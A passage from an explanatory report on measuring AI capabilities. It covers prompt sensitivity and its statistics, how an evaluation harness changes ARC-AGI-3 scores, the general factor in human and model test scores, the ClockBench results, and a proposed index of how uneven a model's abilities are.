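or 2.8 points. If the tester tries a second prompt on 200 other questions, both scores are uncertain, and the standard error of the gap between them is √2 times as large, or 4 points. Two equally good prompts would differ by 3 points or more almost half the time, so a 3-point gap means little. They would differ by 15 points less than once in 5,000 comparisons.

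This calculation applies to two prompts chosen in advance. If a tester tries ten equally good prompts in this way and reports the best and the worst, luck alone produces an expected gap of nearly 9 points. Measuring the spread over many wordings therefore takes more questions per wording than comparing two prompts does. Luck can't account for spreads of 50 or 70 points, but it may contribute to spreads of five or ten when the sample is small.

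Comparing two prompts is more precise when both are tested on the same questions. Much of the uncertainty in a score comes from how hard the sampled questions happen to be, and using the same questions makes that difficulty affect both scores equally. Only the questions on which the two prompts give different results are evidence of which prompt is better.

Suppose a model answers 160 of 200 questions correctly with prompt A and 148 with prompt B, a gap of 6 percentage points. If the two scores came from different sets of questions, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 15% of the time. But if the questions were the same, and the model answered 14 correctly only with A and 2 only with B, the gap is strong evidence that A is better. If the prompts were equally good, each of those 16 questions would be as likely to favour one as the other, and a split at least as uneven as 14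 to 2 would happen only about once in 240 tries.

This is McNemar's test, and both of the older experiments used it. Mizrahi and colleagues compared the original instruction with the best rewording they found for four OpenAI models on ten tasks, and 26 of the 40 differences were significant. Sclar and colleagues compared LLaMA-2-13B with LLaMA-2-70B, and 76% of the reversals were significant in both directions. So prompt sensitivity in those models was not just statistical noise. However, the test can't detect marking errors, because a program that rejects a certain kind of reply does so consistently.

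A tester also has to rerun the original prompt to find out how many answers depend on the wording. If a rewording changes 16 answers and a rerun changes 10, most of the 16 would probably have changed anyway.

### Right once or right every time

Repeated runs also show whether a model fails the same questions every time or is inconsistent on all of them, which an average score can't show. For example, two models could both average 50%. Model A always answers the same half of the questions correctly and always fails the other half, while Model B has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly. The table gives their results when each question is asked eight times.

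| | Average score | Right at least once in 8 | Right all 8 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Model B | 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |

A user could learn which questions Model A answers reliably, but couldn't safely rely on any single answer from Model B. For a real model, a wide gap between the last two columns suggests that its answers vary from run to run, and a narrow gap suggests that its strengths and weaknesses are fixed.

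Which score matters depends on the use. If a program can check the answers, as when code has to pass a test, a developer can generate eight attempts and keep one that works, so the model only has to be right once. A customer who receives a single unchecked reply needs a model that is right every time. Researchers also have to state the number of runs, because the "at least once" score rises with every extra attempt.

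The same comparison can be made across different wordings instead of repeated runs. On a rhyming task, Falcon-Instruct-7B and Vicuna-13B each scored 74% with their best wording, the highest of the 16 open models that Mizrahi and colleagues tested. Their averages over all wordings were 17% and 15%. The best score is relevant to a developer who will search for a good prompt and keep it, though Mizrahi and colleagues advise checking that prompt on new questions, since the highest of many scores is partly due to luck. The average is a better guide to what people will get when they each phrase the request in their own way.

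*Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models could write alternative prompts but could not judge which of them would work best, so a user can't rely on the model to choose the phrasing.

### Measurements on newer models

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, with four kinds of change to the prompt. The first added noise to the words, such as typos, missing small words and stray spaces. The second padded the start and end of the prompt with characters such as quotation marks. The third added context, such as a persona or an emotional phrase. The fourth used GPT-4o to paraphrase the questions. In a check of samples, 99.8% of the altered questions still contained everything needed to answer them. The table shows the drop in score, in percentage points, from the clean prompt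 to the most damaging change of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model | Noise in the words | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion weights | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Of the four changes, paraphrasing is the closest to what people usually mean by rewording, and it lowered most models' scores by less than a point. Romanou and colleagues warn that this may understate the effect of rewording, because a language model's paraphrase may use more standard language than the original and so be easier to read. GPT-5's score fell more, but they ran it with almost no reasoning, and it might do better with more.

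Noise in the words hurt every model, but usually by less than the table suggests, because each figure is the worst result from several changes. In a separate experiment with three of the most damaging kinds of noise, Claude Opus 4.5 lost 2.8 points on average. Writing out its reasoning first made it more accurate overall but reduced the loss only slightly, to 2.4 points. There is no human baseline for the same garbled questions.

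Romanou and colleagues also estimated how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the prompt and how much from the questions. They record each answer as 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and split the variance of these marks in two:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question.

When a model gets the same question right in some versions and wrong in others, part of the variance in its results is within questions. That part was about half of the variance for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the two commercial ones. It would be zero if a model got each question either right in every version or wrong in every version, because all the variance would then be between questions.

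A quarter of the variance can be a small effect, because the total variance shrinks as a model gets better. For a model with 90% accuracy, the total is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and a quarter of that is 0.0225. The chance that two versions of the same question get different marks is twice this number, or 4.5%. For a model with 60% accuracy and a share of one half, the chance is 24%. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so their shares include any run-to-run variation, and they present the shares as upper limits on the effect of the prompt.

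The paper also reports that a single change to the prompts altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases. A ranking counts as altered even if only two nearly equal models swap places. Even the mildest changes reordered the models on about half of the tasks, which suggests that many of the models were close to tied.

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) asked four models what they would attend to first in situations such as rain falling on both an unframed watercolour and a dog in a waterproof coat. Over 262 prompts with four runs each, paraphrasing made no statistically reliable difference to how often the models put the living subject first. The questions had no answer key, so this result concerns the stability of the models' choices rather than their accuracy.

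*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards* (2026) tested models that score images of a robot's movements against a written instruction. Larger models were more sensitive to the instruction's wording than smaller ones in the same family. Reasoning made GPT-5.1's scores more consistent when the instruction was paraphrased, but made Claude Sonnet 4.6's less consistent. Greater size and more reasoning therefore don't reliably reduce sensitivity to wording, at least on this unusual task.

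Very large score gaps caused only by rewording a task are now hard to find in the strongest models. The literature review in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) still treats prompt sensitivity as a well-documented problem, but the largest gaps it lists, 76 and 45 points, both come from Llama 2 models. Wording remains a concern with small models. *Measuring the Microtask Eligibility Gap* (2026) tried four phrasings on small models doing routine jobs and advises anyone using them on the borderline jobs to test several versions of the prompt before relying on a score.

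Changing the form of a question can have a large effect. In *EduArt* (2026), a test of art history, models that scored above 94% on multiple-choice questions could fall below 25% when they had to complete a text in their own words. People also find it easier to recognise an answer than to recall one, so these are better seen as similar tasks than as two wordings of one task.

### The same model in two harnesses

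A prompt is only part of a model's input. In a long task, the harness controls what information remains in the model's context at each step, and this can affect the result far more than the prompt's wording.

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small turn-based games from ARC Prize, a nonprofit that develops AI tests. The games come without instructions, so the player has to find out what the actions do and what the goal is. People can solve all of them. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize published results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version of the GPT-6.2 Astra that led Kelly and colleagues' test. Its best score was 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another, though the two scores also come from different settings for how much the model reasons. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores for every setting.

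| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Each game takes many separate requests to the model. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses the older part of the record when it gets too long (compaction). On the games solved with both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs also used 49% fewer tokens in total.

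According to its testing policy, ARC Prize bases each score on a single run. Chance may therefore explain some oddities, such as why the score in the standard harness was lower with low reasoning than with none. It can't explain the difference between the harnesses, which is at least 35 points at all six settings. OpenAI has put the noise in most evaluations at a few points, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

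The weights were the same in both cases, and the adapter contains no hints about the games. The model could evidently work out almost all of the games, but in the standard harness it was bad at choosing and writing down everything it would need later. A person who forgot each thought after every move and had only their own notes to go on would also play worse. But keeping good notes is a skill, and ARC Prize holds that a future AI with fully general abilities should be able to solve the games without the extra help. So both scores are fair measures, 62.7% of the model working with minimal support and 99.9% of the model together with OpenAI's memory features.

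Some harnesses supply much more than memory. In an earlier test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-built harness and 0% on an unfamiliar game, The Decoder reports. Most of the skill in the first result must have come from the people who built the harness. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepts general settings that are open to every customer but rejects harnesses that are made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

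Comparing scores from different harnesses is misleading. TNW admits that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with the older GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, even though only Sol's score came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, which is still a very large improvement.

Sol's low score had looked like a clear case of jaggedness. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI recalls being puzzled that a model which had solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics did so badly at two-dimensional puzzle games. With retained reasoning and compaction switched on, Sol scored 38.3% and finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the official harness. The 7.8% and 38.3% scores probably come from different sets of games, since OpenAI describes the gain as a tripling, not a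 fivefold increase. Either way, the harness accounted for only part of the apparent gap between Sol's mathematics and its puzzle-solving. Even with its memory restored, the model fell far short of people, who can solve every game.

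## How does a model's profile of abilities differ from a person's?

GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores on puzzle games seemed odd because people who are good at mathematics are usually also good at puzzles. Psychologists have studied this pattern in people for over a century, and researchers have more recently found it in language models too.

### How abilities go together in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. People with better verbal skills, for example, tend to have better spatial skills and memories. A correlation measures the strength of the link, from 0 when scores on two tests are unrelated to 1 when they rise and fall together exactly. Across a wide range of mental tests, the average correlation in people is about 0.45 to 0.50, according to *Evidence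 of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023).

Because the correlations are all positive, a single weighted sum of the test scores can capture much of the variation between people. Psychologists call this dimension the general factor, or *g*. It typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance, according to Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. That range is about what the correlations would lead one to expect. If *K* tests all correlate with each other at *r*, the largest share of the variance that one weighted sum can capture is

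(1 + (*K* − 1)*r*)/*K*.

For ten tests that correlate at 0.5, this is 55%.

The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory is the leading account of how human abilities are organised. It has three layers. The top layer is the general factor. The middle layer contains about 16 broad abilities, such as short-term memory, visual processing and fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems). The bottom layer contains dozens of narrow skills.

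The general factor is a statistical summary and doesn't have to correspond to anything in the brain. Some psychologists think a single capacity, such as processing speed, makes people better or worse at everything. Others think the tests correlate because they draw on overlapping sets of skills.

Individual people are uneven too. Suppose scores on two tests follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.5. People who score two standard deviations above average on one test are in about the top 2%. On the other test, they score only one standard deviation above average, on average, and about one in eight of them is below average. Some of the difference is measurement error, since a person's score varies from one sitting to the next, but much of it reflects a real difference between their abilities.

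Practising one skill also often does little to improve another. Chess masters remember positions from real games far better than beginners do, but they lose most of this advantage when the pieces are arranged at random. A correlation between two abilities across people therefore doesn't mean that training one improves the other.

### Models' scores are even more closely linked

Ilić and Gignac analysed the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests of mathematics, reading, knowledge and reasoning, treating each model like a person taking the tests. Scores on the tests were all positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.73, and a single general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance. A model that did better than others on one test was even more likely than a person to do better on the rest.

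Epoch AI, a research organisation that compiles benchmark results, found a similar pattern in the rank correlations between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and a surprisingly close 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Epoch AI cites these correlations as a reason for combining many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

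These results seem to contradict the claim that models have unusually uneven abilities. Part of the explanation is that the correlations are inflated. Krakauer points out that models are not a random sample from a population, as people in a psychological study ideally are. Developers design each model to improve on earlier ones, so newer models do better than older ones at nearly everything.

A simple example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that ten old models average 40 on each of two tests and ten new models average 70 on each. Within each group, scores on the two tests are unrelated and have a standard deviation of 5. The variance between the groups is 15² = 225 and the variance within them is 5² = 25, so the correlation over all 20 models is

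225/(225 + 25) = 0.9.

Scores on two tests can correlate strongly across models of different ages even if, among models of the same age, a score on one test does not predict the score on the other. The correlation alone would then wrongly suggest that the tests measure almost the same ability. Epoch AI warns about this in its own figures. Results on one of its benchmarks run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and models so far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

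The choice of tests also matters. Nine of Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests came from the same collection, MMLU, and none involved spatial ability. Their tests were also much longer than those people take, which makes scores more reliable and correlations higher. When they used only the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63. The verbal parts of a standard human intelligence test correlate at 0.55 to 0.60, so on short verbal tests the correlations for models are only slightly higher than those for people.

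A single factor also doesn't explain everything about models' scores. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) needed three factors to describe the scores of 29 early models on 27 tasks. Ilić and Gignac expected to find four broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory beneath the general factor, but found only one, a mixture of knowledge and reading. The largest analysis, *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), covers more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard. A general factor plus a separate factor for each of the six benchmarks best explained the models' answers. Hardy and colleagues also found that as models get larger, they can improve on one benchmark while getting worse on another. Many entries on the leaderboard are slightly altered copies of a few original models, so they provide weaker evidence than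 the same number of independently developed models would.

### A second dimension

Epoch AI examined what remained in its own data after removing general ability. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance, then the uncorrelated sum that captures the most of what remains, and so on. The first component gave every benchmark a positive weight and captured about half of the variance, which is within the usual range for people's test scores.

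The second component was high for models that did well at using a computer to carry out long tasks but poorly on video, visual puzzles and very hard mathematics. The author showed this list of strengths and weaknesses to a colleague, who recognised it as a description of Claude, Anthropic's family of models. The five models with the highest values were all Claude models, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI, so the component was named "Claudiness".

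The finding is tentative because the component was only borderline significant and Epoch AI had to estimate many missing scores from those of similar models. The ten models at the two ends date from 2024 and 2025, so newer Claude models may not have the same profile.

Epoch AI uses the result to distinguish between two explanations of the general factor in models, which are close to the two that psychologists give for people. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does on all sorts of tasks, so raising it makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on them all at once because customers want them all. Both worlds would produce much the same scores. Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding and long computer tasks, and this did not make its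 models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

A better test would be a benchmark for some unusual ability that developers have not worked on. If scores on it still followed the general factor, that would support the deep explanation. According to Epoch AI, such a test is hard to design because outsiders don't know what was in a model's training data and so can't tell which abilities are unusual for it.

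### Why correlated scores can hide an uneven profile

Even a perfectly accurate correlation across models would reveal little about a single model's profile. This, more than inflation, is why high correlations are compatible with jaggedness. The following invented scores illustrate the point.

| | Mathematics | Clock reading |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 10 |
| Model B | 75 | 25 |
| Model C | 90 | 40 |
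| People | 50 | 90 |

Scores on the two tests correlate perfectly across the three models, because each model scores 15 points higher on both tests than the one before it. But Model C, the best of the three, scores 40 points above people in mathematics and 50 points below them in clock reading.

Calculating a correlation starts with subtracting each test's average from the scores on that test. The models average 75 in mathematics and 25 in clock reading, so both columns become −15, 0 and 15, which no longer show that all the models are much worse at reading clocks than at mathematics. If every model gained 50 points in clock reading, Model C would match people on that test, but the correlation would still be exactly 1.

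Adding people as a fourth test-taker lowers the correlation from 1 to −0.42, because people are the worst of the four at mathematics and the best at reading clocks. So better models can tend to be better at everything while each still has strengths and weaknesses that no person has. Researchers have to compare real models with people directly to find out whether this is true of them.

### Ten abilities and one total

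Hendrycks, Song and colleagues compared models' abilities with people's in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory as a guide. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They scored two OpenAI models in ten domains, each worth up to 10 points.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
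|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total out of 100** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 scored full marks in two domains but zero in learning and remembering new information, such as details of a film from last weekend or a grocery list from earlier in the day. A person as good at mathematics as GPT-5 who could not remember anything new would need medical attention. GPT-5's four points for retrieval all came from producing ideas and names fluently, and it scored zero for avoiding invented facts.

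The profile compares GPT-5 with an ideal rather than with a tested group of people. A score of 100 describes a highly proficient person who has mastered everything in the test, which Hendrycks and colleagues make clear is a higher standard than a college degree. Real graduates would lose points too, and probably not equally in every domain, so the profile shows where GPT-5 falls short of the ideal but not how much more uneven its abilities are than an actual person's.

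The total also depends on the choice of domains and their weights. Three of the ten domains cover memory. If the total counted only knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, and reasoning, GPT-5 would score 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable, and they recommend publishing the whole profile because a total can hide a critical failure.

A stronger objection to the total comes from Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*. An ordinary average lets a strength in one domain make up for a failure in another, but excellent mathematics can't replace a missing memory. Fourati therefore uses the generalised mean,

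*M*ₚ = ((*s*₁ᵖ + … + *s*ₙᵖ)/*n*)^(1/*p*),

where the *s* values are the domain scores. When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* gets smaller, low scores pull the result down more. Averaged over all values of *p* from −1 to 1, GPT-5's result falls from 58% (the total in an earlier version of the test) to 24%, and GPT-4's falls from 27% to 7%.

The direction of the change is more informative than the exact figure. At *p* = 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, which is zero if any score is zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing zeros with a tiny positive number, and the result depends heavily on which number is used. With the GPT-5 scores in the table written as fractions of 1, replacing the zero with 0.000001 gives a geometric mean of 15%, while replacing it with 0.01 gives 39%. How much a weakness should count also depends on the job. Lacking long-term memory is a serious problem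 for an assistant that works with someone for months, but it hardly matters for answering a single question.

### Models and groups of people on the same scales

GPT-5 is no longer among the leading models. A comparison from September 2026 extends Epoch AI's index from one scale to four and adds nine groups of people, from average people to committees of experts. It uses four scales because people and models fail on different tests, so no single ranking from weak to strong can fit both. Most people solve nearly all the abstract puzzles in ARC-AGI, an earlier relative of the ARC-AGI-3 games, but do no better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse.

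On the scale for scientific knowledge and reasoning, the best models score higher than every group of people. On the scale for abstract puzzles, they probably score higher than the average person but still lower than experts. On the scale for long practical tasks, such as software projects, they have roughly reached the level of skilled people without specialist training. The fourth scale can't be used for a comparison because it consists of old question-answering tests that developers no longer run on their best models.

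Models' lead over people in science is less impressive than it looks. On one chemistry test, people with a doctorate in the subject scored 43% and the best model scored 81%. A test on which specialists score that low mostly measures recall of facts from across the field, which is only a small part of a scientist's work.

The scales rest on very little data, since only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark have a score. The statistical model did not give a single answer until the researchers added assumptions. One was that experts are at least as good as skilled non-specialists on every scale. This is plausible on average, but it rules out experts being better in one area and worse in another, so the index can't show how uneven people are. Even with these assumptions, four of the ten runs of the analysis gave a different result, in which the best models still scored lower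 than average people on abstract puzzles.

### Olympiad gold and analogue clocks

The best-known contrast between a strength and a weakness comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, within the contestants' time limit of four and a half hours. But models could not reliably read an analogue clock. On ClockBench, a set of 720 questions about 180 clock designs, people scored 90.1% on the readable clocks. In March 2026 the best model, GPT-5.4, scored 50.6%, and the other 14 models tested scored between 8.9% and 39.4%.

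When people misread a clock, their median error was three minutes, while the models' median errors ranged from about one to three hours. Slight carelessness could explain an error of a few minutes, but an error of hours suggests that a model has confused the two hands or misjudged where they point.

Stanford HAI also describes an experiment in which researchers trained models on 5,000 artificial pictures of clocks. The models got better at reading clocks in familiar styles, but not photographs of real clocks or clocks with distorted dials or thinner hands. People who learn to tell the time on one clock can usually read others.

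Different companies' models earned the olympiad medal and the best clock score, so the contrast does not strictly describe one model. It probably holds within Google's models too, since no Gemini version on the clock chart scored above 39.4%. The two tests also use different human standards: some of the best young mathematicians in the world for the medal, and people who can tell the time for the clock test. Comparing models with ordinary people on both tests would make the contrast sharper, because most people would solve few or no olympiad problems.

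The mathematics half of the comparison is out of date, as models have since solved open research problems. The clock half may be too, because developers have released several stronger models since March 2026. Most errors in Kelly and colleagues' test were still visual, but the best models made few errors of any kind. The weakness ClockBench measured may therefore be much smaller now, even if it hasn't disappeared.

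### Is a jagged model just unlike a person?

All these comparisons treat people as the standard. The forum post *a bad definition of agi* argues that this is a mistake, and criticises the ten-domain test for using "anthropocentric theories of minds". A low score may only mean that a system doesn't work the way a person does. The post's example comes from a science-fiction novel in which wolf-like animals are no cleverer than wolves on their own but think as one intelligent being in a pack. Testing each animal separately would miss the pack's intelligence. Similarly, the post argues, testing a model without its external memory may miss what the whole system can do.

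The post also points out that Hendrycks and colleagues are inconsistent about workarounds. They treat searching a database as a workaround that hides a weakness, but they let GPT-5 write out its reasoning, which could also count as one. They do justify excluding some workarounds, arguing that keeping everything in a long prompt takes a lot of computation and stops working when a task lasts days or weeks. But this argument concerns what a system can do in practice, and a system with a good external memory might meet that standard without remembering anything the way a person does.

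The objection is right that the choice of scale determines whether people or models look uneven. In the invented example, the models average 75 in mathematics and 25 in clock reading, with a standard deviation of 15 on each test. People are 1.7 standard deviations below the models' average in mathematics and 4.3 above it in clock reading, so they look very uneven on a scale based on models. Krakauer suggests avoiding the problem by describing different kinds of intelligence, animal or artificial, as occupying different "subspaces of competence".

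However, some of the evidence for jaggedness doesn't depend on a human scale. The car-wash question and its gift-card version have different correct answers, so a model that answers both the same way is wrong about one of them. The human scale is also the relevant one for users, because they judge models by what they know of people.

Being unlike people is still not the same as being more uneven than people. To show that a model is more uneven, researchers would have to compare its profile with the profiles of individual people, because an average over many people smooths out each person's strengths and weaknesses. Suppose that people's scores in the example have a standard deviation of 10 points on each test. Model C is then 4 standard deviations above the human average in mathematics and 5 below it in clock reading, a gap of 9. If the two tests correlate at *r* = 0.5 in people, the gap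 between one person's two scores has a standard deviation of

√(2(1 − *r*)) = 1,

so a gap of even 3 would occur in only about one person in 370. By this measure Model C would be far more uneven than any human being. Neither the ten-domain test nor the published ClockBench averages allow the same calculation for a real model, because it requires the scores of individual people on both tests.

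## Can the unevenness of a model be put into a number?

The gap of nine standard deviations between Model C's two scores measures its unevenness, but a gap can compare only two tests. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, by Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), introduces a measure for any number of tests, called the jaggedness index. The paper sets out the method and leaves measuring real models to later research.

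### Choosing the abilities

The index depends on a list of tasks, and Morris and colleagues describe three ways of making one. One way is to list cognitive abilities, such as reasoning and memory. Such a list has about ten to twenty entries, few enough to show on one chart. But these lists come from research on people, so they may leave out skills that people lack. It is also unclear whether a model's score for an ability like working memory is a good predictor of its practical usefulness.

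A list of practical skills, such as coding and writing, is more informative for a buyer. But existing lists are long, and it is hard to justify any selection from them. One American database has 232 work activities, and a European one has about 14,000 skills. The third option is to list what people use models for. This would suit policymakers, but the list would keep changing and always be out of date.

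### From scores to an index

The next step is to put all the scores on one scale. For each task *i*, the method takes the model's score *x*ᵢ, subtracts the human average *μ*ᵢ and divides by the human standard deviation *σ*ᵢ. The result, called a z-score, is the number of standard deviations by which the model is above or below people. A model may be so far above people on one task that this task would swamp the rest, so Morris and colleagues cut off any value beyond a limit *C*, for example 3:

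*z*′ᵢ = max(−*C*, min(*C*, (*x*ᵢ − *μ*ᵢ)/*σ*ᵢ)).

The jaggedness index *J* is the standard deviation of these clipped scores over all *N* tasks,

*J* = √((1/*N*) Σ(*z*′ᵢ − *z̄*′)²),

where *z̄*′ is their average. A model that is equally far above people on every task has a *J* of 0, and so does one that is equally far below them. The highest possible value is *C*. With only two tasks, *J* is half the distance between the two z-scores.

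Morris and colleagues work through an example with two Google models from 2025. The tasks are a 15-question mathematics contest (AIME 2025) and a set of visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-1).

| | AIME score | z-score | ARC-AGI-1 score | z-score | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human average (standard deviation) | 6.24 (3.5) | 0 | 64.2% (22.8) | 0 | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 1.50 |
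| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 2.29 | 75% | 0.47 | 0.91 |

The index fell by 0.60 because the newer model improved more on the puzzles than in mathematics. Morris and colleagues describe this as Gemini becoming smoother, but they offer the case only to illustrate the method, and two tasks are far too few to support a conclusion about Gemini.

A group's average scores give a *J* of 0, but a typical member's scores do not. If people's scores on the two tests follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.5, about one person in 14 has a *J* of at least 0.91, and about one in 380 has a *J* of at least 1.50. Under those assumptions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's profile would be very rare in a person, and Gemini 3 Pro's would be unusual.

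### Perfect scores and superhuman scores

Further checks, which are not in the paper, show that the index counts even a model with full marks on both tests as uneven. Its z-scores would be 2.50 in mathematics and 1.57 on the puzzles, giving a *J* of 0.47. The z-scores differ because full marks on AIME are further above the human average than full marks on the puzzles. To get a *J* of 0, the model would have to score 121% on the puzzles, which is impossible.

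The same ceiling affects the trend. Gemini 2.5 Pro could gain at most 0.51 standard deviations in mathematics but 2.59 on the puzzles, so any large improvement had to come mostly from the puzzles, which narrows the gap. When a model is close to the maximum on its best test, *J* may fall simply because the model has little room left to improve on that test.

Clipping creates a different problem on tests with no maximum score, such as those that count the tasks completed in an hour. Suppose a model is 4 standard deviations above people on one test and 20 above them on another. With *C* = 3, both values become 3 and *J* is 0, but without clipping *J* would be 8. Clipping can also reverse a trend. If a model's scores on the two tests rise from 3 and 0 to 10 and 1, the real gap triples from 3 to 9, but *J* falls from 1.5 to 1.0.

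Morris and colleagues acknowledge that the limit is somewhat arbitrary. They suggest tying it to a human standard, such as the top 1% of people (a z-score of 2.3), or using the median absolute deviation. This is the median distance from the median, so extreme values hardly affect it. But extreme values are often what matters here. If a model scores 2 on eight tasks and −3 on the other two, its median absolute deviation is 0, the same as for a model that scores 2 on all ten.

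### Which people?

The two human averages in the example come from very different groups, so Gemini is compared with talented students in mathematics and with the general public on puzzles. AIME is for students who have already done well in an earlier contest, and Morris and colleagues treat them as experts. The figures for the puzzles come from *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024), whose participants were ordinary adults recruited through an online marketplace for small paid jobs.

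The standard deviation for the puzzles is also the wrong one. Morris and colleagues convert Gemini 2.5 Pro's −1.02 into a place among roughly the bottom 16% of people, which requires the standard deviation between people. The 22.8 points that LeGris and colleagues report is the standard deviation between puzzles, calculated from the share of participants who solved each of 400 puzzles. Most participants were given only five puzzles, so we can learn less from the study about how much people differ. About a third solved every puzzle they tried, and a sixth solved none.

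A correct figure for the spread between people would change the size of *J* but not the order of the two models. If the spread were 15 points, for instance, Gemini 2.5 Pro's *J* would be 1.77 and Gemini 3 Pro's would be 0.78. The average is also uncertain, because 242 of the 946 participants did not finish. LeGris and colleagues put it between 55.9% and 68.9%, depending on how the missing attempts would have gone, so Gemini 3 Pro's *J* could be anywhere from 0.73 to 1.01.

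Comparing the models with different people can reverse their order. Suppose researchers used experts as the comparison group for the puzzles too, and these experts averaged 95% with a standard deviation of 5 points. Both models would score more than 3 standard deviations below that average, so clipping would give both a z-score of −3. *J* would then be 2.49 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.64 for Gemini 3 Pro, so the newer model would appear more uneven despite its far better puzzle score.

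### Which tasks, and on what scale?

The choice of tasks can reverse a ranking just as easily. Fourati reprints the scores of four models on 17 benchmarks from a Google report. On GPQA, the graduate-level science test, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 86.4% and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 88.1%. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of visual puzzles, they scored 4.9% and 17.6%. Gemini has the wider gap between the two tests, 81.5 points against 70.5. But if SimpleQA Verified, a test of factual recall, replaces the puzzles, Gemini scores 54.5% and GPT-5.1 scores 34.9%, which gives GPT-5.1 the wider gap, 53.2 points against 31.9.

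Even with the tasks fixed, the result can depend on how researchers express the scores. In percentages, a rise from 50% to 54% is the same size as a rise from 95% to 99%, although the second removes four-fifths of the remaining errors. Many statisticians prefer log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the proportion of correct answers, because this scale stretches differences near 0% and 100%. The table uses two tests from the same Google report, AIME and MMMU-Pro, which has questions about images.

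| | AIME | MMMU-Pro | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 68% | 20 | 1.24 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95% | 81% | 14 | 1.49 |

In percentage points, the newer model is more even. In log-odds, it is less even. Neither calculation contains a mistake.

### No equal steps

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that no scale for AI capability is the right one, because none is an interval scale. On an interval scale, one unit always stands for the same amount, as a degree Celsius does for temperature. Saying how much better one model is than another requires such a scale.

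The argument is that a test score measures what people care about only indirectly. A maths score measures how well someone answers maths questions, which is a rough guide to how good they are at maths. The score is good enough for ranking people, because whoever scores higher is probably better at maths, but it doesn't measure how much better they are. If one person gets six questions out of ten right and another gets four, it would be absurd to call the first 50% better at maths.

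More elaborate statistics do not solve this. The Epoch Capabilities Index, for example, assumes that

score = *f*(*a*(*c* − *d*)),

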